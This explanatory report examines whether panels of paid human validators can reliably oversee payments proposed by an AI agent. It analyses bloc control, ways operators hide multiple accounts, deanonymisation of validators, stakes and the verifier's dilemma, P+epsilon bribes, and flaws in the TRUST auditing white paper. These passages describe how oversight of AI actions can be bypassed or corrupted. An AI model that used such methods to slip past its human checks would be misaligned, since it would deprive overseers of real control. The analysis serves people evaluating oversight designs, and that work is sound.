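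The 10 is the number of ways the bloc can fill three of the five seats, and the 5 is the number of ways it can fill four. With 19 per cent of the accounts, the bloc has about a 5 per cent chance of controlling a panel, so it would control about 500 panels in a month of 10,000 payments. With 40 per cent of the accounts, the chance is about 32 per cent, or about 3,200 panels a month.

These figures assume that everyone in the bloc acts together, but the study did not show that Idena's 23 entities did so. The three largest entities held roughly 10, 5 and 4 per cent of the accounts. If they acted separately, the chance that any one of them held a majority on a given panel would be only about 1 per cent.

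A bloc can sometimes get a wrong payment approved without a majority, however, because honest reviewers make mistakes. Suppose again that an honest reviewer misses one wrong payment in five, and that the bloc approves everything. If the bloc holds 19 per cent of the accounts, about 24 of the 100 wrong payments would get through, compared with 6 when all the reviewers are honest. If it holds 40 per cent, about 54 would get through.

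Larger panels help against a small bloc. With eleven seats and a majority of six, a bloc with 19 per cent of the accounts would control about 1 per cent of panels, but a bloc with 40 per cent would still control about 25 per cent of them. The firm would also be paying for 110,000 votes a month instead of 50,000. It also has to prevent repeated attempts. If a rejected payment can go to a fresh panel, a bloc that controls one panel in 20 has a better than even chance of getting the payment approved within 14 tries.

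Idena reduced the power of pools by giving each one a single vote on changes to the network, however many accounts it held. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61 per cent of all accounts but only about 2.4 per cent of the votes. A validator network could similarly allow each known group no more than one seat on a panel. But Idena's pools benefited from declaring themselves, since sharing a server cut their costs, whereas operators who want to control a panel would benefit from staying hidden.

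### Signs that one party controls several accounts

An assessor should first trace where the validators' fees go. If the fees of 200 validators end up at one payout address, that needs an explanation. Fees may pass through several addresses, so the assessor should follow them beyond the first transfer and check whether apparently separate groups pay each other. Accounts that are always nearly empty are a weaker sign that one person or group controls many of them. In the 31 large Idena pools, the average balance was about 64 tokens per account, compared with about 1,628 in pools of fewer than 15 accounts, although the small pools varied widely.

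The next check is timing, because accounts that join, vote, withdraw money or close within seconds of each other may be run by one script. In the invoice example, the assessor can also look for validators who vote the same way far more often than chance would predict, especially on payments that turn out to be wrong.

Shared addresses and timing can also implicate innocent people. A family may share a bank account or exchange, and honest validators often vote at the same time because payments arrive in batches. The assessor therefore needs to speak to a random sample of validators, without going through the people who recruited them. Each could join a live call, sign a fresh message with their own key and describe a payment they recently reviewed. A person who has never seen the key will probably struggle to do this, unless the operator has prepared them or is signing on their behalf during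 the call. Even long-standing members of a community can mislead. One who asked the Idena team for improvements to its phone software in 2021 later turned out to be an operator with more than 1,400 paid accounts.

A careful operator can avoid most of the technical signs by using a separate payout address for each account, adding random delays and occasionally voting against the rest of the group. Before delegation, Idena's operators ran each account on its own server with its own internet address, so the accounts looked like independent participants. Ohlhaver and colleagues say operators had little reason to hide their transfers at the time, because Idena did not penalise them, and expect future operators to hide them more carefully. The most important arrangement may never be recorded on a blockchain, since an operator can phone people to tell them how to vote and pay them in cash.

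## Linking validators to qualified, accountable people

Five validators may be separate living people and still be unqualified, or related to the manager who runs the AI agent. If they release €40,000 to a fraudster, the firm may have nobody to question or sue. Proof of personhood doesn't solve these problems, because its designers want it to reveal as little as possible about the person.

Proposals to fill the gap mostly rely on digital credentials. Ontology's *When human oversight becomes a compliance requirement*, published in June 2026 by a blockchain project that sells the identity layer it recommends, reduces an audit to six questions. They concern people who review a model during training, but they apply just as well to people who approve payments:

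1. Which people did the reviewing? Each reviewer gets a lasting identifier that no platform owns.
2. Were they distinct, real people? The network checks this with proof of personhood.
3. Did each of them judge similar cases alike over time? Reviewers carry a record of their consistency from job to job.
4. Who made each judgment, and when? Reviewers sign and timestamp every one.
5. Can anyone flag a reviewer who turns out to have cheated? The issuer of the credential can revoke it.
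6. Does the evidence survive if a vendor disappears? Reviewers hold their own credentials.

These questions are sensible, and a crowd-work platform whose worker IDs mean nothing after the contract ends would struggle to answer them. Idena's trouble with puppeteering shows that proof of personhood is not yet settled, although Ontology claims that standards bodies settled the necessary technology years ago. None of the six questions covers whether a reviewer was qualified, even though Ontology draws a comparison with drug companies, whose batch records must be traceable to named, qualified people. A consistent record doesn't show that a validator is qualified, since one who approves all 10,000 payments is perfectly consistent but misses the 100 wrong ones.

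iProov, which sells face verification, has a shorter list that covers some of what is missing. According to Biometric Update's *iProov warns of 'accountability vacuum' with rise of autonomous AI agents*, the company wants the right person with authority to decide, enough context for a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity.

### What a validator's credential would contain

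A decentralised identifier is a string of characters that a person generates with their own software instead of receiving it from a company. It points to a file containing the person's public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from whoever controls the identifier. A verifiable credential is a statement about that person, which an issuer such as a professional body signs with its own key. The holder keeps it in an app and shows it on request.

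Selective disclosure lets the holder show some parts of a credential and hide others. In one common method, the issuer hashes each field and signs the list of hashes. The holder then reveals only the chosen fields, and the verifier checks that each one matches a hash on the signed list.

The issuer can cancel a credential using a Bitstring Status List, a long row of zeros and ones that it publishes online. Each credential has a position in the row, and the issuer cancels the credential by changing the zero at that position to a one. Verifiers download the whole row, so the issuer doesn't learn whose credential they are checking.

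Take Maria, an invented validator in the invoice example. Her credentials might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Who could vouch for it | Shown with each vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A string that leads to her public key | Her own software | Yes |
| Name and address | As in her passport | An identity checker | No |
| Qualification | Accountant since 2019 | A professional body | Yes |
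| Skill at this task | Passed an invoice-fraud test in March 2026 | Whoever ran the test | Yes |
| Independence | No job, shares or relatives at the firm | Maria declares it, and somebody has to check | Yes |
| Liability | Contract, and insurance up to €50,000 | The network and the insurer | No |
| Validity | Until March 2027; position 48,213 in the status list | The issuer | Yes |

No single issuer could vouch for all of this. A professional body can confirm whether Maria passed its exams, but not whether her brother works in the firm's purchasing department. Its exams may not have tested whether she can spot a changed bank account. The network could run such a test, but it earns money from having plenty of validators, so it has an incentive to pass everyone. The firm under audit also has an incentive to pass everyone if it wants its payments to go through quickly.

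Ontology distinguishes attestation, where a company asks others to take its word, from provenance, a record that a sceptic can check. A credential is partly an attestation. Its signature lets an auditor check who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but the auditor still has to take the issuer's word for the contents. It therefore makes sense to audit the issuer by checking what it tested, how many applicants failed, who pays it and how many credentials it has revoked. If all 2,000 applicants passed, for example, passing the test is probably weak evidence of competence.

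Revocation also depends on somebody discovering the misconduct. If 200 validators share the 50,000 monthly votes, Maria casts about 250 a month. If the issuer learns on 1 October that she has been selling her votes since the start of July, about 750 votes must be reviewed again, and some of the money may be gone. The network must also have stored her status at the time of each vote, because the list normally shows only her current status.

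Some designs document the AI agent more thoroughly than the people who check it. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024), which proposes the ETHOS framework, would give every agent a digital identity containing its risk tier, audit results and performance logs. The human validators would have stakes and reputation scores. Subject experts might get more weight in votes, which would help, but somebody would still have to establish who is an expert. A reputation score is weak evidence of expertise, since people earn it by taking part.

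### How a pseudonymous account leads to a person

Anyone who can link validators to their votes can profile, threaten or bribe them, but if nobody can, validators can approve fraudulent payments without being held accountable. Many blockchain projects try to avoid this choice by letting people act under a pseudonym, usually an account address, but this protects honest validators less than it seems to.

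*Blockchain is Watching You* (Béres, Seres and colleagues, 2020) collected 890 readable Ethereum account names that people had put in their Twitter profiles. The public ledger showed which services those accounts had used, including gambling and adult sites. For 129 names that each had exactly two accounts, the study tested ways of finding the second account from the first. These methods rely on people's tendency to use both accounts at the same hours, pay similar fees and deal with the same counterparties. They produce a ranked list of candidates rather than a certain match, but a short list may be enough for blackmail.

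A more recent attack connects an account to an internet address. After someone sends a transaction, their wallet app automatically checks whether it has gone through. The check is encrypted, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Tells All*, could recognise it from the size and order of the data packets. They then listed the accounts that had a transaction confirmed just before each check. The victim's account is on every list, and after three or four transactions it is usually the only account on all of them. The success rate on Ethereum reached 95.33 per cent.

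The attacker must be able to watch the victim's internet traffic, so the danger comes more from internet providers, employers and governments than from ordinary fraudsters. The figure applies to people who transact infrequently, who make up 99.97 per cent of Ethereum's users, so it might not cover someone who writes votes to the chain all day. In the invoice example, the firm anchors the approvals itself, so Maria's votes would not expose her in this way, but moving her token earnings could.

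Server validators have a similar problem. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024) located more than 15 per cent of Ethereum validators using four computers over three days. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, distinguishes anonymity in theory from anonymity in everyday use and reports that even currencies built for privacy leak information through their users' habits.

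Suppose each vote goes onto a public chain in readable form under the validator's own key. After a year, Maria has cast about 3,000 votes. If she once puts her account name on a social media profile, anyone can link all of those votes to her and see what hours she works and how often she votes no. A supplier can find out that she rejected its invoice. A fraudster can look for validators who approve everything, offer them money and check on the ledger that they voted as agreed.

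A new key would protect only her future votes. She would also lose her reputation unless she transferred it, which would link the new key to the old one. Ontology's lasting identifiers and consistency records increase the harm, because a single leak reveals more when the record is longer.

### Proving a qualification without a name

Zero-knowledge proofs ease the conflict. Maria could prove that an approved body has certified her as an accountant, and that her credential is still valid, without revealing her name or the credential. Selective disclosure alone is not enough. If she hides her name but shows position 48,213 in the status list with every vote, anyone could use that number to link her votes, just as they could use her name.

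However, the proof shows only that somebody had access to Maria's credential. She could lend her phone to an unqualified cousin, and every vote would still carry a valid proof of her qualification. A face check at each vote would make lending harder, but data protection law may prevent a network from requiring one. According to Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator's biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*, Spain's data protection authority decided that people must have an alternative to biometrics, because consent is not free if they cannot use the service without giving it. The AVPA, an association of age-check companies that sell biometric checks, replies that every practical alternative relies on a device or a secret that people can share. Despite its members' commercial interest, the AVPA is correct about sharing.

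The dispute already has commercial effects. Yoti, an identity company that the Spanish authority fined €950,000, planned to halt its app in Spain on 10 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). An appeal could bring the app back. Offering an alternative may not be enough either. Croatia's regulator fined a casino €2.59 million over optional fingerprint checks, partly because the casino could not justify taking four fingerprints from each player (Fox Rothschild, 2026, *Biometric Consent Cannot Cure Excessive Data Collection*).

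If a proof hides Maria's name from everyone, the firm can't use it to identify her after a fraud. One remedy is for a third party to keep the names and disclose one only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Maria then has to trust the third party not to disclose her name for other reasons, and the auditor has to trust that the name on file is real. The auditor can test this by asking the third party to disclose a few names, with the validators' consent, and contacting those people.

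### Data protection law and permanent ledgers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects validators as well as customers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Under the final version (EDPB, 2026), a public key is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person, for example after a data breach. Some respondents to the consultation wanted to exclude wallet addresses whether or not they could identify anyone, but the EDPB (2026) refused in its report on the responses.

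A hash of personal data also counts as personal data under the guidelines, even if it is salted. A salt is a long random string that software adds to a file before hashing it. Without one, a supplier who knows the format of the firm's approval files and the details of its own invoice only has to guess the validator and the vote. With 200 validators and two possible votes, it can hash all 400 combinations and see which one matches the public hash. Keeping the salt secret prevents this. If the firm later deletes both the file and the salt, the hash should no longer identify anyone, provided the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure.

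Under the UK regulator's draft guidance on research data, whether data is personal depends more on who holds it. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. By that reasoning, a salted hash might be personal data for the firm, which has the salt, but not for a stranger.

People can ask a firm to erase their data, but erasing it is difficult on a ledger designed to be permanent. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It expects designers to ensure that deleting off-chain data leaves nothing on the chain that identifies anyone. If they have not planned for this, compliance may require deleting the whole blockchain. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the EDPB's draft ignored how blockchains work, but the final version still contains this warning.

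The limits on how long a firm may keep data also cover public keys and the transactions people sign with them, which is a strong reason not to let validators write votes directly to a public chain. The firm can instead keep the names, votes and signatures in its own database and publish only salted hashes from its own account. But once it deletes a salt, nobody can use the hash to show who approved a payment, so it needs to keep the salt until the audit and any likely dispute are over. The GDPR allows firms to refuse erasure when they need the data for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation.

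The EDPB prefers permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who can take part, because they make it clearer who is responsible. But if the firm or its vendor is that authority, the ledger is less independent of them. Complete anonymity may be impossible anyway. Anti-money-laundering rules require crypto businesses to identify their customers and keep the data for at least five years, so an exchange where Maria sells her tokens could connect her account to her name.

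### Regulators' orders on World's iris data

A network that relies on World ID also depends on a biometric database that regulators in several countries have restricted. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2024), ordered the company behind World ID to provide a proper erasure procedure, obtain explicit consent for certain steps and delete some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. It also reprimanded the company for storing iris codes in plain text from July 2023 to May 2024, according to DL News' *Sam Altman's World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. World said it had deleted those codes, and it appealed to a court in Ansbach.

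Erasure creates a problem for proof of personhood. If World deletes everything it derived from a person's iris, that person could presumably enrol again, and a validator network would count them as two people. World could prevent this by keeping enough data to recognise them, but then it would not have erased everything.

Other regulators objected to the payments World offered for scans. Colombia's authority found that the payments had influenced people's consent and ordered the deletion of sensitive data, according to heise online's *Data protection violation*. São Paulo prosecutors are seeking at least R$240 million over more than 400,000 scans and allege that people received R$300 to R$700 for each one, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID's biometric data collection practices*. The Philippine regulator ordered World to stop scanning and found no technical proof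 for the claim that the Orb deletes biometric data within seconds. The company planned to appeal, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*.

Thailand suspended World's iris collection in November 2025 and ordered the project to delete data from 1.2 million people. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* attributes the order to the health security office, while ForkLog attributes it to the data protection regulator. BCLP's *Worldcoin directed by HK data privacy regulator to cease operations* reports that Hong Kong's privacy regulator told the project to stop scanning faces and irises there. Spain and Portugal suspended the project's scanning in 2024 after complaints about scanning minors, although DL News reports that it has since resumed in Portugal.

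These orders rest on different laws, and some are under appeal. A buyer should still find out which countries the validators live in, and how the network would check new validators if a regulator stopped enrolment in one of them.

### Named professionals on a register

The firm could avoid much of this by hiring accountants under their own names. It would check each accountant against a professional register, sign a contract that sets out their liability, and ask about ties to the firm's staff and suppliers. The names need not be public, as long as the auditor can see them. After a fraud, the firm would know whom to question and could complain to their professional body.

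Digital signatures can help link approvals to accountable people without a validator network. EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics regulations, misconceptions threaten to undermine EUDI Wallets*, one intended use is the qualified electronic signature, which the law recognises only after a thorough identity check. An accountant could sign each approval this way, and the firm could still record a salted hash of the file on-chain.

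Fewer reviewers might also be enough. Suppose two accountants check each payment independently, each misses one wrong payment in five, and both must approve. About 4 of the 100 wrong payments would get through, compared with 6 for a panel of five that needs three approvals. The work would fall from 1,670 hours a month to about 670. But either accountant could block a genuine payment. If each wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, the firm would have to sort out about 200 delayed payments a month.

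Named accountants can still be careless, and a fraudster inside the firm may know whom to bribe. The accountants also depend on the firm for their income, which a network of outsiders is supposed to avoid. To compare the two arrangements, an auditor can pick 20 approved payments and ask for the names of the people who approved each one, proof of their qualifications when they approved it, and a way to contact them without going through the firm or the network.

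## Paying and penalising validators so that they review

A firm that knows who its validators are can pay them for good work and penalise them for bad work. But most networks record only the vote, and a validator who approves all the invoices without checking them is right 99 times in 100. When errors are rare and checking takes effort, validators earn the most for their effort by approving everything, a problem blockchain researchers call the verifier's dilemma.

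A flat fee per vote gives validators no financial reason to review. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) models people who check whether someone did the work of training an AI. In its basic design, if a checker earns no more for catching a cheat than for passing honest work, the best strategy is never to check. Recruiting more checkers doesn't help. According to *Flow* (2019), the design paper for the blockchain of that name, the incentive to approve without checking remains even if nobody colludes.

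### The stake that makes careful review worthwhile

Suppose Maria, the accountant from the invoice example, earns the same fee however she votes. Reviewing an invoice properly costs her *c* in time. If she approves without looking, she saves *c* but runs a risk. A share *q* of the payments are wrong, somebody later discovers a share *d* of the wrong approvals, and each discovery costs her a stake *S*. Her expected loss per vote is the product of the three, so careful review pays only if

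*c* < *q* × *d* × *S*

Suppose a validator earning $15 an hour takes two minutes to review a payment, so each review costs $0.50, and 1 per cent of payments are wrong. If half of the wrong approvals are discovered, the stake must exceed $100 for skipping reviews to cost the validator more than doing them. If only 5 per cent are discovered, it must exceed $1,000.

The fee does not appear in the condition because Maria gets it whether or not she reviews. Paying her more per vote only helps if she could lose the job, because she then risks her future earnings as well as her stake.

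The condition also assumes that a careful reviewer catches every error. If she misses one wrong payment in five, reviewing spares her only four-fifths of the penalties, and the minimum stakes rise to $125 and $1,250. Her fee would also have to cover the $31 or so a month that she would lose to honest mistakes on her 250 votes.

A buyer should check that the network takes a stake for every wrong approval, not just the first. Blind approval saves Maria $125 of work a month, so a $100 stake that she can lose only once is not enough to deter her. The stake also has to stay locked long enough for complaints to arrive. If validators can withdraw their stakes after seven days, they may already have done so when a supplier complains after 60 days that its money never arrived.

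The required stake rises as the AI improves. If the agent's errors fell from 100 a month to 10, the minimum stakes of $100 and $1,000 would become $1,000 and $10,000. *It Takes Two* (2024) states a general theorem that, as the share of cheats approaches zero, no reward with a fixed upper limit can cover the cost of checking. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found the same pattern in simulations of Ethereum. The incentive to skip checks grew when there were fewer invalid transactions, and it was stronger for small operators than for large ones.

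That study suggests ensuring that some transactions are invalid. In the invoice example, the firm could add seeded errors, which are payments it knows are bad, to the queue. If it added one for every 100 real payments and always penalised validators who approved it, the $1,000 stake would fall to about $48. But validators may learn to recognise the seeded errors, and *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) notes that they might then check only the work of whoever plants them. It also considers hidden rewards that validators would find only by searching properly, such as a code on the second page of an invoice. These would pay careful validators even when the agent makes no mistakes.

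### Paying validators for agreement

The truth about an invoice often emerges when a supplier complains. But nobody may ever establish whether an AI's advice was sound or its summary fair, so *d* is close to zero in these cases and no stake is large enough. Many designs therefore pay validators for agreeing with each other.

This can produce honest votes. If Maria expects the other validators to examine the invoice, her best guess at what they will see is what she sees, so she does best by reporting it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the classic result, by Miller and colleagues in 2005. Their method, peer prediction, pays each person according to how well their report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. If everyone starts from the same beliefs and expects the others to be truthful, each person does best by being truthful too.

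However, another stable outcome is for everyone to approve everything, since nobody would then gain by doing anything else. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that such empty agreement can pay at least as well as honesty.

In the invoice example, approving everything pays better than careful review. Suppose the network pays a validator $1 each time they agree with one randomly chosen colleague, and that careful validators miss one wrong payment in five but never reject a genuine one. Two careful validators agree on all the genuine payments and on 68 per cent of the wrong ones. Since 1 per cent of payments are wrong, they agree 99.68 per cent of the time overall. Two validators who approve everything agree every time, without reviewing any payments.

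Maria gains little by reviewing carefully, even if all the other validators do. If she approved everything, she would still agree with a careful colleague 99.2 per cent of the time, so careful review raises her pay by less than half a cent per vote and costs her 50 cents. Careful review would be worthwhile only if the payment for agreement exceeded $104 per vote.

Newer mechanisms try to make empty answers less rewarding. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people to rank items and paying them according to how many pairs they put in the same order as a randomly drawn peer. A network could ask validators to rank ten payments from most to least suspicious, so they couldn't just click "approve" ten times. Validators could still settle on an easy rule, such as ranking by amount. The experiments used simulated data and an existing dataset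 of people's sushi preferences, so they do not show how paid validators would respond.

Some schemes pay validators even when their votes are wrong. *It Takes Two* criticises one such mechanism, DMI, because a validator who reverses every vote, approving fraudulent payments and rejecting genuine ones, still earns the maximum reward.

Validators can also copy each other's votes. Commit-and-reveal voting is designed to prevent this. Each validator first publishes a salted hash of their vote, which hides it from the others. Once everyone has done so, they reveal their votes and salts, and software checks them against the hashes. But validators can still agree on their votes beforehand, and if 99 payments in 100 are genuine, a validator can approve them all without reviewing any and usually be right. A validator can also prove their vote to a briber by sharing the salt early.

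### Bribes that cost the briber nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a further weakness of paying for agreement, which it credits to Andrew Miller. The attack targeted SchellingCoin, a proposed system that relied on people voting honestly because they expected others to. *P* is the normal payment for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra sum.

Suppose a fraudster wants five validators to approve a false invoice, and the network pays each validator $1 for voting with the majority. The fraudster promises $1.01 to anyone who votes to approve, but only if the majority rejects the invoice.

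| The validator's vote | If the majority rejects | If the majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | $1 from the network | Nothing |
| Approve | $1.01 from the fraudster | $1 from the network |

Each validator earns more by approving, whatever the others do. If all five accept the fraudster's offer, the majority approves and the fraudster owes them nothing. *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a forum post, describes a Bitcoin version in which an attacker promises 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who helps steal 25, but pays only if the theft fails.

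The fraudster needs to set aside very little money as security. The fraudster owes the bribe only if at least three validators reject the invoice, so at most two can claim it, and $2.02 covers both. If the network also takes $100 from anyone who votes with the minority, the bribe must rise to $101.01 each and the security to $202.02. The fraudster gets the security back if the attack works. A blockchain makes the promise more believable because software can hold the money and pay it out automatically.

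The attack can still fail, because some validators will refuse to approve a fraud at any price, and one of them may report the offer. It is also free only while the network defines a correct vote as one that matches the majority. If the network penalises validators when a supplier later proves the fraud, the fraudster has to compensate them for that risk even after winning the vote.

But a bribe that covers a validator's expected loss may be small. Maria's expected loss from approving one fraudulent payment is $50 if she stakes $100 and has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered, or if she stakes $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance. A fraudster could therefore buy three votes for a little over $150 and receive €40,000. A stake large enough to make validators read the invoices may be far too small to stop them selling their votes. The risk of losing their licence or being prosecuted probably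 deters a named accountant more than a stake would.

Spreading the votes over more people doesn't necessarily make bribery more expensive. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman studied bribes to the operators who add blocks to a blockchain. When there are many small operators, each barely affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so each may accept a small bribe. Buterin makes the related point in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) that a participant big enough to attack successfully pays nothing for the attack.

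### The $7 million Polymarket dispute

A dispute in March 2025 shows how such a vote can go wrong even when the facts are public. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, relies on an oracle called UMA. Oracles are services that supply facts about the outside world to software on a blockchain. Other oracles copy data from a chosen website, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* guarantees where the data came from but not that it is correct. With UMA, anyone can propose an answer by putting up a $750 bond, and holders of the UMA token vote if somebody disputes it.

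The bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. According to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025), about $7 million was at stake. Between 24 and 25 March the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent, and the bet was settled as "yes", although there was no official agreement. Many users suspected that a large tokenholder had manipulated the vote. ForkLog relays a claim by the news account Wu Blockchain that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25 per cent of the votes, through three accounts.

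CoinDesk reports that Polymarket admitted the bet had been settled too soon and against expectations. But it denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds, defended UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules.

If the 25 per cent figure is right, voters used about 20 million tokens in total, and the holder could not have won unless others voted the same way. They may have read the rules of the bet differently, or they may have expected "yes" to win and wanted to be on the winning side. The case shows that token votes produced an answer that Polymarket itself considered premature, on a question that anyone could check in the news, but it doesn't prove that one person bought the result. The public has no similar way to check a validator's approval of a private invoice.

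### TRUST: paying machines, models and people to audit AI

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published in April, is a more elaborate attempt to solve these problems. It proposes a network that audits an AI model's written reasoning, or an agent's actions, before anyone relies on them. Software splits the reasoning into segments at five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and sends each segment to one of three kinds of auditor.

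| Auditor | Assumed error rate | Share of the work | Cost per check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, such as a calculator | 0% | 60–70% | $0.001–0.01 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Language model | About 5% | 25–35% | $0.01–0.10 | 1–5 seconds |
| Human expert | About 30% | 5–10% | $1–10 | Minutes to hours |

The network draws auditors at random, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen. They vote by commit-and-reveal, and a segment passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it. The segment results then decide whether the whole piece of reasoning passes.

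Human auditors earn a reward *R* when they agree with the consensus. When they disagree, they lose a penalty *P* with probability *s*, which is higher for auditors with a poor record. An honest auditor with error rate *e* can expect to earn, per segment,

(1 − *e*) × *R* − *e* × *P* × *s*

In the white paper's example, the reward is 6, the penalty is 8, the honest error rate is 30 per cent, and *s* is at most 50 per cent. An honest auditor earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3 per segment. A malicious auditor, who always votes wrongly, loses 4.

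The central theorem is that, with suitable settings, valid reasoning rarely fails the audit, honest auditors almost certainly profit, and malicious auditors almost certainly lose money. In the example, with 1,440 segments in 24 hours, the probability that an honest auditor does not profit is below 10⁻⁸⁰.

That number is less impressive than it looks because the theorem requires settings that give honest auditors a positive expected income. An auditor who expects to earn 3 on each of 1,440 independent segments will almost never end the day with a loss. The result's usefulness depends on whether real auditors behave like the ones in the model.

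The model leaves out the lazy auditor. Its formula does not include the effort of reviewing, and it counts a vote as correct if it matches the consensus. In an earlier paper on the same system, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) put the share of reasoning segments that are actually correct at 70 to 85 per cent. If the share is 85 per cent and the consensus is always right, an auditor who approves everything would earn at least 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.5 per segment, 50 per cent more than the honest auditor. On the invoices, with 99 per cent correct, approving everything would earn about 5.9.

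The 2025 paper warns that if many auditors approve everything, errors could get through at nearly twice the rate. It proposes seeding errors to catch these auditors, and predicts that their reputations will decay. But reputation in TRUST is a running average of agreement with the consensus. It would settle near 85 per cent for an auditor who approves everything and near 70 per cent for an honest one, so the penalties would fall mainly on honest auditors unless the seeded errors were frequent enough to reverse that order.

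The malicious auditor in the model always votes wrongly, so it is also easier to catch than a real one, who would have no reason to do that. Suppose Maria votes honestly on 249 payments a month and sells her vote on one other. At the example's rates, she earns about 747 for the honest votes and loses at most 8 for the one she sold. The white paper acknowledges that the model doesn't cover such strategic behaviour, and relies on reputation, secret votes and random assignment to limit it.

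### TRUST's 30 per cent bound and the human vote

Huang and colleagues claim that TRUST guarantees correct results with up to 30 per cent malicious participants. The claim depends on the two-thirds rule, which requires four correct votes on a panel of five validators with equal stakes, and so tolerates one wrong vote. If all five are honest but each errs 30 per cent of the time, they will cast 1.5 wrong votes on average.

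The white paper's example has five human seats, a 30 per cent error rate and a 10 per cent chance that a seat is malicious. It gives the probability of at least four correct votes as 84.7 per cent. But under the paper's own formula, each seat votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the probability of at least four correct votes is only 39 per cent. If the chance that a seat is malicious rises to 30 per cent, that probability falls to about 18 per cent.

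The system as a whole could still look reliable, because people handle so little of the work. Suppose a piece of reasoning has 100 segments of equal weight, and people check seven of them. The white paper recommends a pass threshold of between 55 and 75 per cent of the total weight. The other 93 segments can meet that threshold even if the human panels reject all seven of theirs.

The white paper adds that every step on the path from the goal to the final answer must pass, which would give people a veto if one of their segments is on that path. An auditor should check that a real system enforces this rule. If it doesn't, a verdict that combines machine and human votes may have been the same without the human votes.

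People may also drop out of the process when the network is busy. To reduce delays, the 2025 paper suggests replacing slow human auditors with language models on simpler segments. It also suggests assigning extra auditors and accepting only the first answers, which favours auditors who answer without reading. The paper also proposes releasing provisional results while people are still voting, but recommends waiting for the vote in high-stakes uses such as financial auditing. A payment released provisionally may be impossible to recover.

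A firm that relies on TRUST to claim human oversight should therefore be able to show, for each payment, which votes came from people, what those people saw, and whether their rejection would have stopped the payment.

### What the TRUST experiments measured

The main experiment used 200 samples of AI reasoning in which every step was already labelled correct or incorrect. TRUST reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.7 per cent for a simple majority of language models and 67.7 per cent for the best single model. When the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the votes to imitate corrupt auditors, TRUST's accuracy was 63.4 per cent and the majority's was 61.4 per cent. That two-point lead is smaller than the 3.8-point variation they report for TRUST. They did not report a test at 30 per cent, and flipping a fixed share of votes does not test whether someone could bribe the auditors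 of one valuable payment.

Another test measured whether models favour their own reasoning. TRUST removed this bias but was right only 34.1 per cent of the time. One model working alone was right 60.9 per cent of the time, although it strongly favoured its own work.

Human auditors took part in a small study. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science checked AI solutions to ten maths problems, alongside language models and software. TRUST scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of the reported errors are real, and on which 1 is perfect. The students scored 0.77 without it, and most of the single models about 0.5. (The 2026 white paper reports the same scores but gives the number of participants as 30.)

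This is reasonable evidence that people and machines together can check short maths problems better than either alone. But ten problems is a very small sample, and TRUST's score dropped to 0.40 when the researchers split the reasoning in simpler ways. The study also doesn't show how students would behave after thousands of repetitive cases with their own money at stake.

The white paper's most relevant result for the invoice example comes from tests with AI agents. Approval by TRUST reduced the share of harmful actions from 8.2 to 0.4 per cent and added an average delay of 340 milliseconds. Elsewhere, the white paper gives the time for a human check as 60 seconds or more. If the average delay covers all actions, at most about 1 in 176 could have waited for a person. Automated checks would then account for almost all of the improvement, which may not hold outside the tests.

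Allen and colleagues surveyed the field in August 2026 and found no real adoption of decentralised governance in mainstream AI, so there is little evidence from actual use to weigh against these weaknesses.

### When several validators rely on the same AI

The calculations for TRUST also assume that auditors make mistakes independently. The white paper acknowledges that this may be false, for example when several language models make similar errors, and recommends using models from different families. The same problem affects human validators who consult an AI.

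As before, five validators who each independently miss one in five wrong payments let through about 6 of the month's 100. Now suppose some of them paste each invoice into the same AI tool, which also misses one in five, and copy its answer.

| Validators who copy the same AI | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|
| None or one | About 6 |
| Two | About 10 |
| Three or more | 20 |

Three validators are enough to remove the benefit of the panel, because they always vote together and have a majority. The result could be worse if the tool resembles the agent that proposed the payments, since it might miss the same things. If it missed 60 of the 100, all 60 would be paid.

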